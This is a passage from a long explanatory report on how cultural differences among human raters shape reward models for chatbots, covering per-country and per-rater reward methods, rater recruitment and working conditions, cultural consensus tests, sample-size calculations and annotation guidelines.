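Oh and colleagues reason that a strong disagreement is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view, while a mild one may be a subtle cultural difference. Giving strong disagreements less weight is a sensible way to limit noise, but it is risky when groups draw category boundaries differently. If nearly everyone in the global data thinks the modest denial is a lie and nearly everyone in one country thinks it isn't, the method gives that country's clearest disagreements the least weight.

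The researchers tested the method on the chatbot conversations in PRISM, using participants from seven countries. The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two replies a person from that country preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. "Tuned" means they adjusted the filter and β.

| Country | Global model | Trained on all the country's pairs | New method | New method, tuned |
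|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 59.9% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 64.2% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.3% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 67.7% | 63.4% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points is for Mexico. Before tuning, the method beat ordinary training on the country's pairs by an average of 0.6 points, but it did worse in four of the seven countries. Tuning raised the average advantage to 1.3 points. With Tülu 3, a larger and more recent global model, the best version of the method reached 63.0%, compared with 62.6% for that model alone.

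The choice of pairs mattered. Average accuracy was 63.7% with the filter and 60.3% when the researchers kept the same number of pairs at random. But the filter needs the weights, because without them the model learned to contradict the global model so often that its accuracy was only 47%, which is below chance.

Oh and colleagues also compared the reward models' scores for possible survey answers with the answers people in four countries gave. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the method raised agreement from about 83 to 92 in Chile, Mexico and Canada but did not improve it in Australia. The gains are large, but the researchers chose these four countries because the method had done best there on PRISM. They also don't report how ordinary training on each country's pairs would have scored.

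### Predicting each rater's label

A company can also model raters individually. In a typical design, one shared network, trained on everyone's labels, turns each text into a list of numbers that represent its features. A small separate part for each rater, trained only on that person's labels, then uses these numbers to predict that rater's label. The company can add up the predicted labels of any set of raters, including people who never saw the text.

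Whether a model with separate parts for each rater captures boundary differences depends on what those parts can learn. If each rater gets only one number, added to all their scores, the model can learn only how strict each rater is. If each rater has their own weights for features such as harm and incivility, the model can also learn that one person labels killing immoral but not spitting, while another does the reverse.

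A new user hasn't labelled anything yet, so the model needs a few of their choices. Oh and colleagues describe two methods that work this way. PAL treats each person's preferences as a blend of a few typical sets, and VPL infers a hidden description of the person from their past choices.

A calculation shows how fast this can work. Suppose 70% of users are like Claire and choose a modest denial one time in ten, while 30% are like Lin and choose it eight times in ten. If a new user chooses the modest reply once, the probability that she is like Lin rises from 30% to 77%:

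(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

If she makes the same choice in a second, similar case, it rises to 96%. The model doesn't need to know her nationality. Real users don't fall into two types, though, so a real system would need to see more of each user's choices, and what it learned about modesty might not help it predict their preferences about swearing.

### A reward that shows how divided people are

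Instead of giving each reply one score, a reward model can give it a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this as a remedy for the hidden disagreements in pooled data. In one version, the model predicts an average and a spread for each reply, and the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is:

Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

If A's average is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.7, raters choose A about 84% of the time. If A's spread is 3, they choose it only about 63% of the time. Therefore, a reply that never wins or loses by much, whether its rivals are good or bad, probably divides people. The model can learn this without data on who made each choice, as long as the reply appears in enough different comparisons.

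Suppose everyone gives the plain reply 6 out of 10, while 70% of people give the modest reply 5 and 30% give it 8, for an average of 5.9. With a single score for each reply, the two would look almost equally good to everybody. The ranges show that people disagree only about the modest one. A cautious company could compare the scores near the bottom of each range, 6 and 5, and choose the plain reply.

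This method uses no information about the user, so it can't give Lin the reply she prefers. It shows that people disagree, but not who is on which side or why. With preference pairs, a wide spread could come from a difference in boundaries or in evaluation. With ratings, it could also come from some raters being stricter than others.

### Training for the worst-off group

A company that wants one chatbot for everybody can still protect smaller groups. It trains a reward model for each group, then repeatedly finds the group the chatbot serves worst and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's average score. It stops when no change would help the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF is one such method.

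In the kitchen case, going by separate reward models, people like Claire gain 2.20 points when they get the plain reply instead of the modest one, and people like Lin gain 1.39 points from the modest reply. If each group's less preferred reply counts as 0, the two groups do equally well when the chatbot gives the plain reply 39% of the time:

0.39 × 2.20 ≈ 0.61 × 1.39 ≈ 0.85

The result would be the same if people like Lin made up 3% of raters instead of 30%, because the method does not use group size.

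This method can represent boundary differences, but it too assumes that a point means the same in every group. If people like Lin chose less consistently, their gap might shrink from 1.39 points to 0.5. They would then seem to gain less from their favourite reply, so the method would give it 81% of the time instead of 61% to compensate. With ratings, the strictest group would usually look worst off, even when it isn't, because it gives low scores to everything.

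Oh and colleagues describe a variant, Group Robust Preference Optimization, that focuses on the group whose choices the model predicts worst. This avoids comparing satisfaction between groups, but a group may be hard to predict simply because its raters are careless.

The table compares the four methods.

| Method | Can it represent boundary differences? | What it needs to know about the user |
|---|---|---|
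| Reward model for each group | Yes, between groups but not within them | Their group |
| Predicting each rater's label | Yes, if raters have their own weights | Some of their choices |
| Range of scores | Only that people are divided | Nothing |
| Worst-off group | Yes, but everyone gets the same chatbot | Nothing |

None of these methods can distinguish a boundary difference from an evaluation difference. If Lin prefers the modest reply, they can learn to predict her choice, but they can't show whether she considers the denial honest or a kind lie.

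### Objections to keeping groups apart

Gârbacea argues that personalised rewards would help people with unusual preferences without making the chatbot worse for anyone else. She cites tests in which personalised models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones. The objections are that such methods stereotype people, have too little data and apply different standards to different users.

A reward model for China would apply the preferences of the majority of Chinese raters to every Chinese user. Yet even students in Beijing were divided over whether to call killing "immoral". Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can hide minorities within a country. They also trained only on English conversations, so their model for Mexico reflects the preferences of Mexicans who chat in English.

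A pooled model also makes assumptions about people, since it treats everyone as the average rater, but that doesn't justify sorting users by country. Predicting individual choices is a better answer to this problem, especially if users can see and correct what the system has inferred about them, as Gârbacea recommends.

Having too little data is a harder problem. Oh and colleagues used countries with more than 20 participants and kept 15% of the people for testing, so a country near the minimum would have only three or four people in its test, and one person's taste can look like a national trait. Gârbacea replies that developers can share most of a model between users and store only a small adjustment for each. This reduces the computing needed, but the adjustment still has to be learned from people's choices. Larger datasets help more. The typical rater in Community Alignment took part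 in 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

The third objection is that a chatbot with different standards for different users is hard to audit and may be unfair. In response, Gârbacea would let tone, length and level of detail vary freely, allow variation on sensitive topics with safeguards, and keep the same rules for everyone on factual accuracy and harm to other people.

Personalisation works well for tone, but not for disputed categories. In the kitchen example, if the woman's modest denial is a lie, it deceives the manager, so the same rule should apply to every user. If it is just good manners, the chatbot could reasonably adapt to the user's culture. The company therefore has to decide whether the denial is a lie before it can decide whether to personalise the advice, and Claire and Lin may disagree about whether it is.

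## Choosing raters

Even if Claire and Lin both rated every reply carefully and honestly, the chatbot would turn out differently depending on which of them the company hired.

### Who rates for the leading companies

OpenAI and Google get many of their ratings from people who work for other firms. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT. They summarise what they think each user wants, then use written guides to rate and critique several replies. Some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which recruits people to train AI and says it hires them for their expertise and judgement.

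Google has used thousands of raters from outside firms, including Accenture and, previously, Appen, according to a *Guardian* article quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Some raters take the work because they can't find other jobs. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a Canadian graduate who looked for media work for four to five months before joining xAI to train its chatbot, Grok.

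The trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time for each task felt it was often too short. Hurried raters make more random errors, which hide real differences between groups.

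Little is publicly known about where the leading companies' raters grew up. AWU-CWA and TechEquity call the supply chain "highly opaque". A company that recruits raters for expertise or availability doesn't choose their mix of cultures, and may never find out what it is.

OpenAI's contractors also judge replies to other people's questions. They sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which can include where the user may live. A rater in Ohio might have to decide whether advice suits a user in Osaka. If she tries to judge it as the user would, her label reflects her guess about Japanese manners as well as her own category boundary.

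### Raters who use AI

OpenAI's contractors are not supposed to use AI for their ratings, and several have lost their jobs for doing so, Cox reported in September 2026. One contractor told him that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Nobody has published a rate. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. These signs are most useful for checking written comments. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better, waits a minute and clicks on its choice leaves much less evidence.

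Suppose 70% of raters in one country and 40% in another would call a reply unsafe when judging for themselves. If 30% of raters in each country instead submit the same chatbot's answer, and that answer is "safe", the "unsafe" rates fall to 49% and 28%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 21, and the majority label in the first country changes from "unsafe" to "safe". If the chatbot's answer were "unsafe", the rates would rise to 79% and 58%, also a gap of 21 points.

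Answers that raters take from models would probably lean towards secular, self-expression values, as the models' replies did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. If raters in Cairo and Chicago consulted such models, both groups' answers would shift in that direction.

Telling AI raters to answer as local people may not make their answers as varied as those of human raters. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had language models play four residents of each of 20 countries and answer 310 moral dilemmas. Two simulated residents of the same country agreed about 95% of the time with one model and 94% with a larger one. These figures suggest that a panel of AI raters would understate disagreement within a country, although both models were small and the figures don't show how much the simulated countries differed from one another.

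Raters' use of AI could also create a false cultural difference. If raters in one country rely on a chatbot because the task is in their second language, while raters elsewhere don't, the comparison is partly between people and a chatbot.

Human raters can distort the data even without using AI. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst reply. Raters who choose at random shrink the gap between two countries as much as raters who use AI. Those who deliberately pick the worst reply shrink it twice as much, because each one cancels out an honest rater. If 30% of raters in each country reversed their honest labels, the 30-point gap would shrink to 12.

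### Country, cultural zone, values or language

The simplest way to recruit a culturally varied group is by country, but a person can have ties to several countries. All the raters in DIVE, the dataset of AI-generated images, lived in Britain or the United States but were born in at least ten countries. Saakyan and colleagues prefer to go by where raters were born or have lived longest, since recent immigrants may not have adopted local norms. They trust nationality less than birthplace because people with two nationalities may report the one that pays better on rating platforms.

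Research on modest lies supports doubts about choosing raters by current residence. People who had moved from China to Canada in adolescence answered much like people in China, but Canadian-born children of Chinese descent did not. Asking "Where did you live as a child?" would have told the two groups apart, while asking about ancestry or current residence would not.

Cultural zones are useful when a company has too few raters in each country to compare countries. The zones come from a map based on the same two value contrasts that define Saakyan's quadrants. These contrasts account for over 70% of the differences between countries in the World Values Survey. But the map isn't designed to predict how people apply categories, such as whether they call a modest denial a lie. It places the Philippines in the Latin America zone. Hong Kong and mainland China are both in the Confucian zone, although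 Buchtel's students in Hong Kong and Beijing differed widely over whether to call killing "immoral".

Raters' values are probably a better guide than their demographics. Saakyan and colleagues cite research in which individuals' moral values or rating habits predicted safety labels better than their demographic groups did. But measuring values takes time and money, and the questionnaires can give inaccurate results.

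For example, some questionnaires have made the United States look more collectivistic than Japan, as Chicago Booth's *The Danger of Resentment and Social Exclusion* mentions. Heine's team blamed such results on the reference-group effect. In *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course*, Talhelm, Wei and colleagues (2026) accept that this effect and response styles play a part, but they think researchers made the more basic mistake of confusing collectivism with general warmth towards other people, when it is about duties in close relationships. A new scale based on such duties captured cultural differences better in a study of 100 cultures.

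People with close ties can also be suspicious of one another. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong* describes research in which people in China were more wary of members of their own group than Americans were. People in Ghana were much more likely than Americans to believe that their friends were plotting against them.

A company that wanted raters with a strong sense of family duty could therefore recruit friendly people by mistake if it used an older questionnaire. A man in Chicago who likes everyone he meets might score higher than a woman in Chengdu who distrusts her cousins but pays their school fees.

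Raters who share a language can still disagree. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) asked native Arabic speakers to rate the cultural appropriateness of AI replies on a five-point scale, then examined the 50 replies with the most disagreement, all of which had received both a 1 and a 5. Because of how these replies were selected, they don't show how common such disagreement is. Carelessness is a less likely cause, since the raters had not worked implausibly fast. Some of the disagreement may reflect national differences, because Arabic is spoken in many countries.

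Language still matters for recruitment because it determines which words appear on the form. Someone who reads *bu daode* is answering a different question from someone who reads "immoral". A company that recruits only English speakers in Beijing also gets an unusually educated group. If its chatbot will speak Chinese to people there, raters who judge Chinese replies in Chinese are the better choice.

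Groups within a country can differ as well. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens had 262 Americans, chosen to match the population by sex, age and race, rate 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than White participants. In a separate task, Black participants also rated emails as more polite. Since they gave higher numbers in both tasks, a general tendency to choose higher numbers could explain part of the differences. The analysis also treated each person's ratings, usually 50, as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

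### Reading a person from a country's average

A company can't infer an individual rater's views from their country's average. In D3CODE, country accounted for only 2.9% of the variance in ratings.

An average can even suggest the wrong direction. In this invented example, raters in two countries label the same posts.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters with traditional values | 20% | 80% |
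| Posts those raters call unsafe | 22% | 48% |
| Posts the other raters call unsafe | 32% | 58% |
| Posts called unsafe overall | 30% | 50% |

Traditional people are more lenient than their neighbours in both countries, even though the more traditional country, B, is stricter overall. Something other than traditionalism makes everyone in country B stricter, perhaps a law or a recent scandal. A company that recruited traditional people in country A to stand in for country B would get 22%, which is even further from country B's 50% than the result from an ordinary sample in country A.

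This mistake is called the ecological fallacy. Saakyan and colleagues risk it by assigning each rater to a quadrant based on the average values of the rater's country. A secular feminist from a traditional country, for example, counts as a traditional rater.

### How the choice of people changes which model wins

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts, some about their values or something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 AI models answered, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The 8,011 conversations took place in late 2023.

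The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than it did overall, and a small Llama model from Meta ranked seven places lower in Asia. Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, ranked seven places higher in Africa.

Some of this may be chance. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 people, the order of the top ten models changed a great deal between groups, and the regional groups were much smaller than the full sample. The topic also mattered. The model Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not when people could ask about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite.

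In another analysis, Kirk and colleagues had small groups each choose the model they rated highest, then calculated how satisfied other people would have been with that choice. They did this separately for the British and American samples, which roughly matched each country's population.

Groups of 10 or 20 people were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that others liked less. In the American sample, all-male groups made worse choices for the whole population than mixed groups. Groups of 100 white people, however, seemed to make slightly better choices for the whole population than representative groups of 100, but worse ones for people who weren't white. White people are a majority of Americans, so pleasing them raises the average. A company that looked only at average satisfaction could therefore conclude that it should hire fewer minority raters.

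No model pleased everyone. If the most popular one appeared alongside three others chosen at random, Americans would pick it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

PRISM is better evidence about preferences than about category boundaries. Participants preferred longer replies and disliked refusals, which may be unrelated to what they consider "harmful". They all spoke English and worked through the same online platform. The sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated, even though the researchers set quotas for each region.

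### Testing whether raters share an answer key

A company that recruits 20 raters in Lagos needs to know whether they share one category boundary or use several. Anthropologists have a similar problem when they interview villagers about plants or illnesses without knowing the right answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed cultural consensus theory as a solution in *Culture as Consensus*.

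Tennis players agree with one another about the rules of tennis more often than people who have never played, because the players know the answers and the others are guessing. The pattern of agreement within a group should therefore show both what the group's answers are and who knows them best. This inference assumes that everyone answers independently, that each person is equally reliable on every question, and that the whole group shares one set of answers.

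Two people who guess on yes-or-no questions will match half the time, so the first step is to correct for luck:

corrected agreement = 2 × (share of matching answers) − 1

According to cultural consensus theory, the agreement between two raters, corrected for guessing, equals one rater's competence multiplied by the other's. A rater's competence is the chance that they know the group's answer instead of guessing.

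Suppose Ana, Bola and Chidi each decide whether 100 replies contain a lie. Ana and Bola give the same answer 86 times, Ana and Chidi 77 times, and Bola and Chidi 74 times. The corrected agreements are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Ana's competence is:

√(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9

Bola's is then 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and Chidi's is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6. The company can now estimate the answer key by giving Ana's answers the most weight, without being told which replies contain lies.

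With only three raters, almost any pattern of agreement fits the theory. Four raters form six pairs but have only four competences to estimate, so the data can contradict the theory. The usual test is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden patterns behind many correlations. If everyone uses the same key, one pattern should explain most of the agreement. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* follows the common rule that the first pattern should explain more than three times as much as the second.

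Romney and colleagues tried this in a Guatemalan town, where 24 people had sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious. The first pattern in the answers explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, so people seemed to share an answer key. They had also sorted the diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, a traditional distinction in the region. For remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, so people did not seem to share a key.

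The theory identifies what a group believes, whether or not it is true. In a general knowledge test with 41 American students, the method identified 39 of 40 answers correctly without the answer key. It got the other wrong because most students believed that Burton was the star of the film *Spartacus*. Romney's team warns that the theory isn't suitable for personal preferences. A company could use it to study whether people call something a lie, but not which of two honest replies they prefer.

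### Two boundaries can pass as one

The test can also miss exactly the kind of difference a company is looking for. The following calculation is not from the paper. Suppose half the raters use one key and half use another, everyone is equally competent, and random error is too small to matter. The first pattern then outweighs the second by:

ratio = (share of items on which the keys agree) / (share on which they differ)

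If the keys differ on 10% of items, the ratio is 9, and the raters easily pass as a single culture. They would still pass if the keys differed on almost a quarter of the items. Saakyan's team flagged about 10% of items as culturally sensitive, so the test could easily miss differences of that size.

Minority raters are especially likely to be misjudged. Suppose one rater in ten uses an answer key that matches the majority's no more often than chance. The ratio would again be 9, and these raters would get competence scores close to zero, as if they knew nothing. A company that removed its lowest-scoring raters would remove the entire minority. Researchers do use agreement to check quality. For example, Pei and Jurgens dropped one of the eight people in their pilot study because of a low competence score from a different statistical model. That person may have been careless, but we can't tell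 from the score alone.

One remedy is to subtract the agreement that a single answer key would predict and check whether the remaining agreement follows group lines. *What makes partnerships work?* did this for beliefs about why partnerships succeed and found a broad consensus, but also signs of separate beliefs within subgroups. Another remedy is to use a model that allows several answer keys from the start, as *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) does. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) applies such a model to people's opinions about AI.

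Some anthropologically minded critics object to looking for a single answer key. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) argues that disagreement is a normal part of any culture, and criticises tests of AI models that treat the majority's answer about a norm as correct. That is a good reason to report how divided a group is, but a company still needs to know whether the people who disagree with the majority are guessing or using a different category boundary.

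### How many raters a comparison needs

When a group does share an answer key, a few raters are enough to find it. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine raters with an average competence of 0.7 can determine the answers to at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence.

Comparing two groups on one item takes many more. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 40% in another would call a certain reply unsafe. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there isn't one. A standard formula for the number of raters in each group is:

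n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.7 − 0.4)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is 39.2, so the company needs 40 raters per group. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 42.

Smaller differences take far more people, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

| "Unsafe" rates in the two groups | Raters needed per group |
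|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 20 |
| 70% and 40% | 40 |
| 60% and 40% | 95 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 |

With five raters per country, as in CREHate, a company would usually miss even a difference of 70% to 40%.

Testing many replies also increases the number of false alarms. If a company compared two groups of raters on 1,000 replies and the groups didn't differ on any of them, it should still expect about 50 false alarms. To keep the risk of even one false alarm at about 5%, it would need roughly 120 raters per group for each reply, or 240,000 labels in total.

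A company could save money by collecting a few labels on every reply and then asking 40 new people per group about the replies that look divisive. The second set of raters has to be new because some replies will have looked divisive only by chance. If the same 40 people rate every reply, the company also learns more about those 40 people than about their country.

### Language models as raters and as a filter

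Collecting so many labels is expensive, so companies might want an AI model to predict how different cultures would answer. Saakyan and colleagues tested this with 7,119 items from DICES-990, CREHate and D3CODE. For each item, a model had to predict whether most people in each cultural quadrant would call it unsafe. They trained two small models on part of the data and asked two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each quadrant would.

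They scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding unsafe items and penalises false alarms. Their baseline was the score a model would get by calling everything unsafe. The models beat it on DICES-990 and CREHate but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three with raters from all four quadrants. For two of those quadrants, every model scored about the same as the baseline or lower.

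Saakyan and colleagues conclude that language models shouldn't replace human raters from different cultures. But all four models they tested were small or built for speed, so the best models of late 2026 might do better. Some of the majority views the models had to predict also came from only three people, and even a perfect model of a culture would often fail to predict what three of its members said.

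AI models may be more useful for finding the items that need a varied group of raters. The researchers trained two models to separate 485 culturally sensitive D3CODE comments from 485 that every quadrant considered safe. The models reached F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.71, only a little better than the 0.67 that flagging every comment would score when half are sensitive. Only the first result was a statistically significant improvement.

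Even a weak filter can save work. Suppose one item in ten is sensitive, and a filter catches 70% of those but also flags 30% of the others. It would flag 34% of all items, and about a fifth of the flagged items would be sensitive, twice the share in the full set. The varied group of raters would never see the other 30% of sensitive items, but the company could estimate how many it was missing by also sending the group a random sample of unflagged items.

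### Whose boundary should count

A company can learn from better recruitment where different people draw the line, but it must still decide whose line to follow. One hard case is a post in CREHate that praised Uganda's fight against homosexuality and associated gay people with violence and "grooming". Most raters in one country labelled it as hate, but only one of five in another did. Five people are too few to establish a country's view, but even if a larger sample confirmed that most people there didn't consider the post hateful, the company would still have to choose which country's judgment to use.

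A company might follow its users' judgments, since its chatbot affects them and the company has no obvious right to overrule their morals. In a country where most users see no hate in the post, the chatbot could then write similar ones. But gay people in that country are users too, and the majority would have outvoted them on whether an insult aimed at them is hateful. Kirk and colleagues ask whether "legitimate" human feedback should have limits, partly because what some people want from a chatbot can conflict with other people's interests.

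The company could instead ask the people the post is about. Gay raters may recognise "grooming" as an old accusation against gay people, where others see an ordinary concern for children. In some countries, though, they can't safely tell a recruiter that they are gay. Uganda, for example, punishes homosexuality with long prison sentences.

Deciding who is affected is also hard. The D3CODE comment about how slowly the Catholic Church changes offended some raters too. If the people a comment is about always decide, Catholics could stop a chatbot from criticising their church. Supporters of Uganda's laws might say that the post affects them too, as parents.

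A representative world sample would stop any single country from imposing its view, but a small minority still couldn't win a vote on its own. If 5% of raters were gay and all of them labelled a post as hate, along with 40% of the other raters, the total would be 43% and the majority label would be "not hate". Adding more countries or raters wouldn't change that label unless a larger share of the other raters also called the post hate.

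The last option is for experts to apply one written standard everywhere. A rule against attacking people for their sexual orientation would cover the Ugandan post but not the complaint about the Church, which criticises an institution. Outsiders could check whether the company followed the rule, and gay people would have the same protection in every country.

That protection comes from the rule, however, because equally skilled experts would approve the post if their rule banned only threats and slurs. Somebody has to choose the rule, and people who disagree about the post will probably disagree about the rule too. A company that uses experts this way can't claim to be following human preferences in general. It should say that it has decided protecting a minority matters more than agreeing with most raters in some countries.

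Labels from the other groups would still be useful. Gay raters could point out coded insults that the rule misses, and a representative sample could show where most people will object to the rule.

Users have a stronger claim in the kitchen case. If the woman tells her manager she has no idea who cleaned up, the manager loses very little, and nobody attacks a minority. A company could reasonably have people like Lin rate the advice meant for them.

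## Designing the annotation task

After choosing its raters, a company has to decide what to ask them. If Lin leaves the box marked "recommends lying" empty, she may be giving her own opinion, guessing at the company's, or following a rule in the instructions. The company can specify in the instructions which of these it wants, and well-chosen questions can show why she and Claire disagree.

### A rater's own view or a written standard

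*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written standard whether or not they agree with it.

Descriptive labeling works like a survey. It suits a company that wants to know which posts people in Lagos find hateful, or wants a model to predict how different groups would answer. But each item needs dozens or hundreds of raters to represent a population, and an unusual label could reflect a sincere belief or a mistake.

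Prescriptive labels suit a company that wants a model to follow one policy, as social media firms do when they moderate posts. If raters disagree, somebody has misapplied a rule or the rule is unclear, and the company can correct either. Outsiders can also read the policy and criticise it. However, the labels don't show what the raters believe.

Röttger and colleagues compared the approaches with 60 raters in Britain, split into three groups of 20. All of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, which earlier raters had disagreed about. The first group reported whether they personally found a post hateful. The second applied detailed guidelines. The third had only a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members.

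| Instructions | Average agreement between raters | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 74% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

The 74% agreement was only about 7 percentage points higher than if raters had labelled posts at random, using "hateful" at the same overall rate. Detailed guidelines made a large difference. The short definition made none, and raters who were given it disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave their own view, so they probably relied on their own view too.

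Because everyone in the experiment lived in Britain, it doesn't show that people in different countries would apply the guidelines the same way. A rule can contain words whose boundaries vary, such as "abusive". The researchers who first labelled these posts used a definition that depended partly on the writer's apparent intent, and societies differ in how much weight they give to intent.

High agreement also doesn't show that a label is right. Suppose the guidelines define a lie as any statement the speaker knows to be false, even a modest one. Claire and Lin would both tick the box for the kitchen advice. If the guidelines make an exception for modesty, both would leave it empty. They agree either way because whoever wrote the guidelines has drawn the boundary for them. Lin may not have changed her mind, but the company can no longer see her view in her label. Röttger and colleagues warn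 that guideline authors may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in writing the rules.

The least useful task neither properly asks raters for their own views nor gives them a full definition to apply. For example, it might ask "Is this a lie?" with two lines of definition. If raters in Beijing and Vancouver then gave different answers, the company wouldn't know whether they had different views or had read the definition differently.

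*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters also record which guideline they applied to each item, since most projects lose this information. If Claire cites a rule against deception and Lin cites an exception for politeness, the company knows which two rules to reconcile. Recording a rule takes extra time, and it helps only if the guidelines cover the case.

### Disagreement that has little to do with culture

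Raters can disagree for more ordinary reasons than differing morals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of replies. Raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement.

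| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request was ambiguous | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the replies | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
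| Both replies refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair could have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements came from ambiguous requests or from what they call "response style", meaning how the chatbot writes, not how a rater uses a scale. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

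HelpSteer2's raters disagreed on a quarter of the pairs even though they all lived in the United States, so differences in country of residence can't explain their disagreement. A company that found the same amount of disagreement between raters in Cairo and Chicago would have no reason to attribute it to culture until it had checked how much raters disagreed within each city.

The study doesn't show that culture is unimportant, though. It identifies how the replies differed, but not why some people prefer long replies, and such tastes may vary between countries. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that sources of disagreement interact: when a text is ambiguous, people from different groups may interpret it in systematically different ways. The causes are also the researchers' own interpretations, and three researchers who sorted the same pairs separately agreed only moderately.

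The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. Disagreements about refusals were much more common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests. Values would probably matter more in a task about lying or bullying than in a question about necklaces.

Some of the ordinary causes of disagreement are easy to fix. A company can tell raters to ignore length and format, and it can add the details that an ambiguous request leaves out. But it can't rely on an AI judge to find the pairs of responses that people disagree on. In MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner for 74% of those pairs, about as often as for pairs on which people clearly agreed (73%).

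### Defining a word or describing an act

Raters can interpret a familiar word differently without realising it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Asking them again wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would consistently answer their own version of the question. The paper argues that a company should respond to this kind of disagreement by improving the question, and that personalised chatbots make sense only when people really want different things.

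Adding a definition is one way to improve the question, but short definitions seem to have little effect. They made no difference in Röttger's experiment, and in D3CODE, Davani and colleagues found that a definition narrowed the gap between regions only slightly.

The company could instead leave out the disputed word and describe the act. It could replace "Does this reply recommend lying?" with "Does this reply advise the user to say something she knows is false?" Claire and Lin should both say yes about the kitchen advice, even if only Claire would call it a lie. This keeps a difference in what people call an act from being mistaken for a difference in how they see it.

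A description can miss cases that the word would have caught. If the chatbot had told the woman to say "somebody must have stayed late", her statement would have been true but misleading. A rater might well object to that on a form about honesty, but would have to answer "no" to a question about false statements. The company also doesn't learn which acts its users would call lies, which matters if the chatbot is asked something like "Did my sister lie to me?"

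The evidence for describing acts to raters instead of naming them is indirect. Smith and colleagues used cartoons to find out which acts each word for bullying covered. Jiang and colleagues told survey participants what a post contained and asked only how bad it was. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives raters in several countries either the word or the description and tests whether the description makes their labels more similar.

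### Splitting one question into several

Raters who are asked "Which reply is better?" have to weigh all of a reply's qualities at once. Two raters may agree that one reply is more useful and the other is safer, but still choose differently because they weigh usefulness and safety differently.

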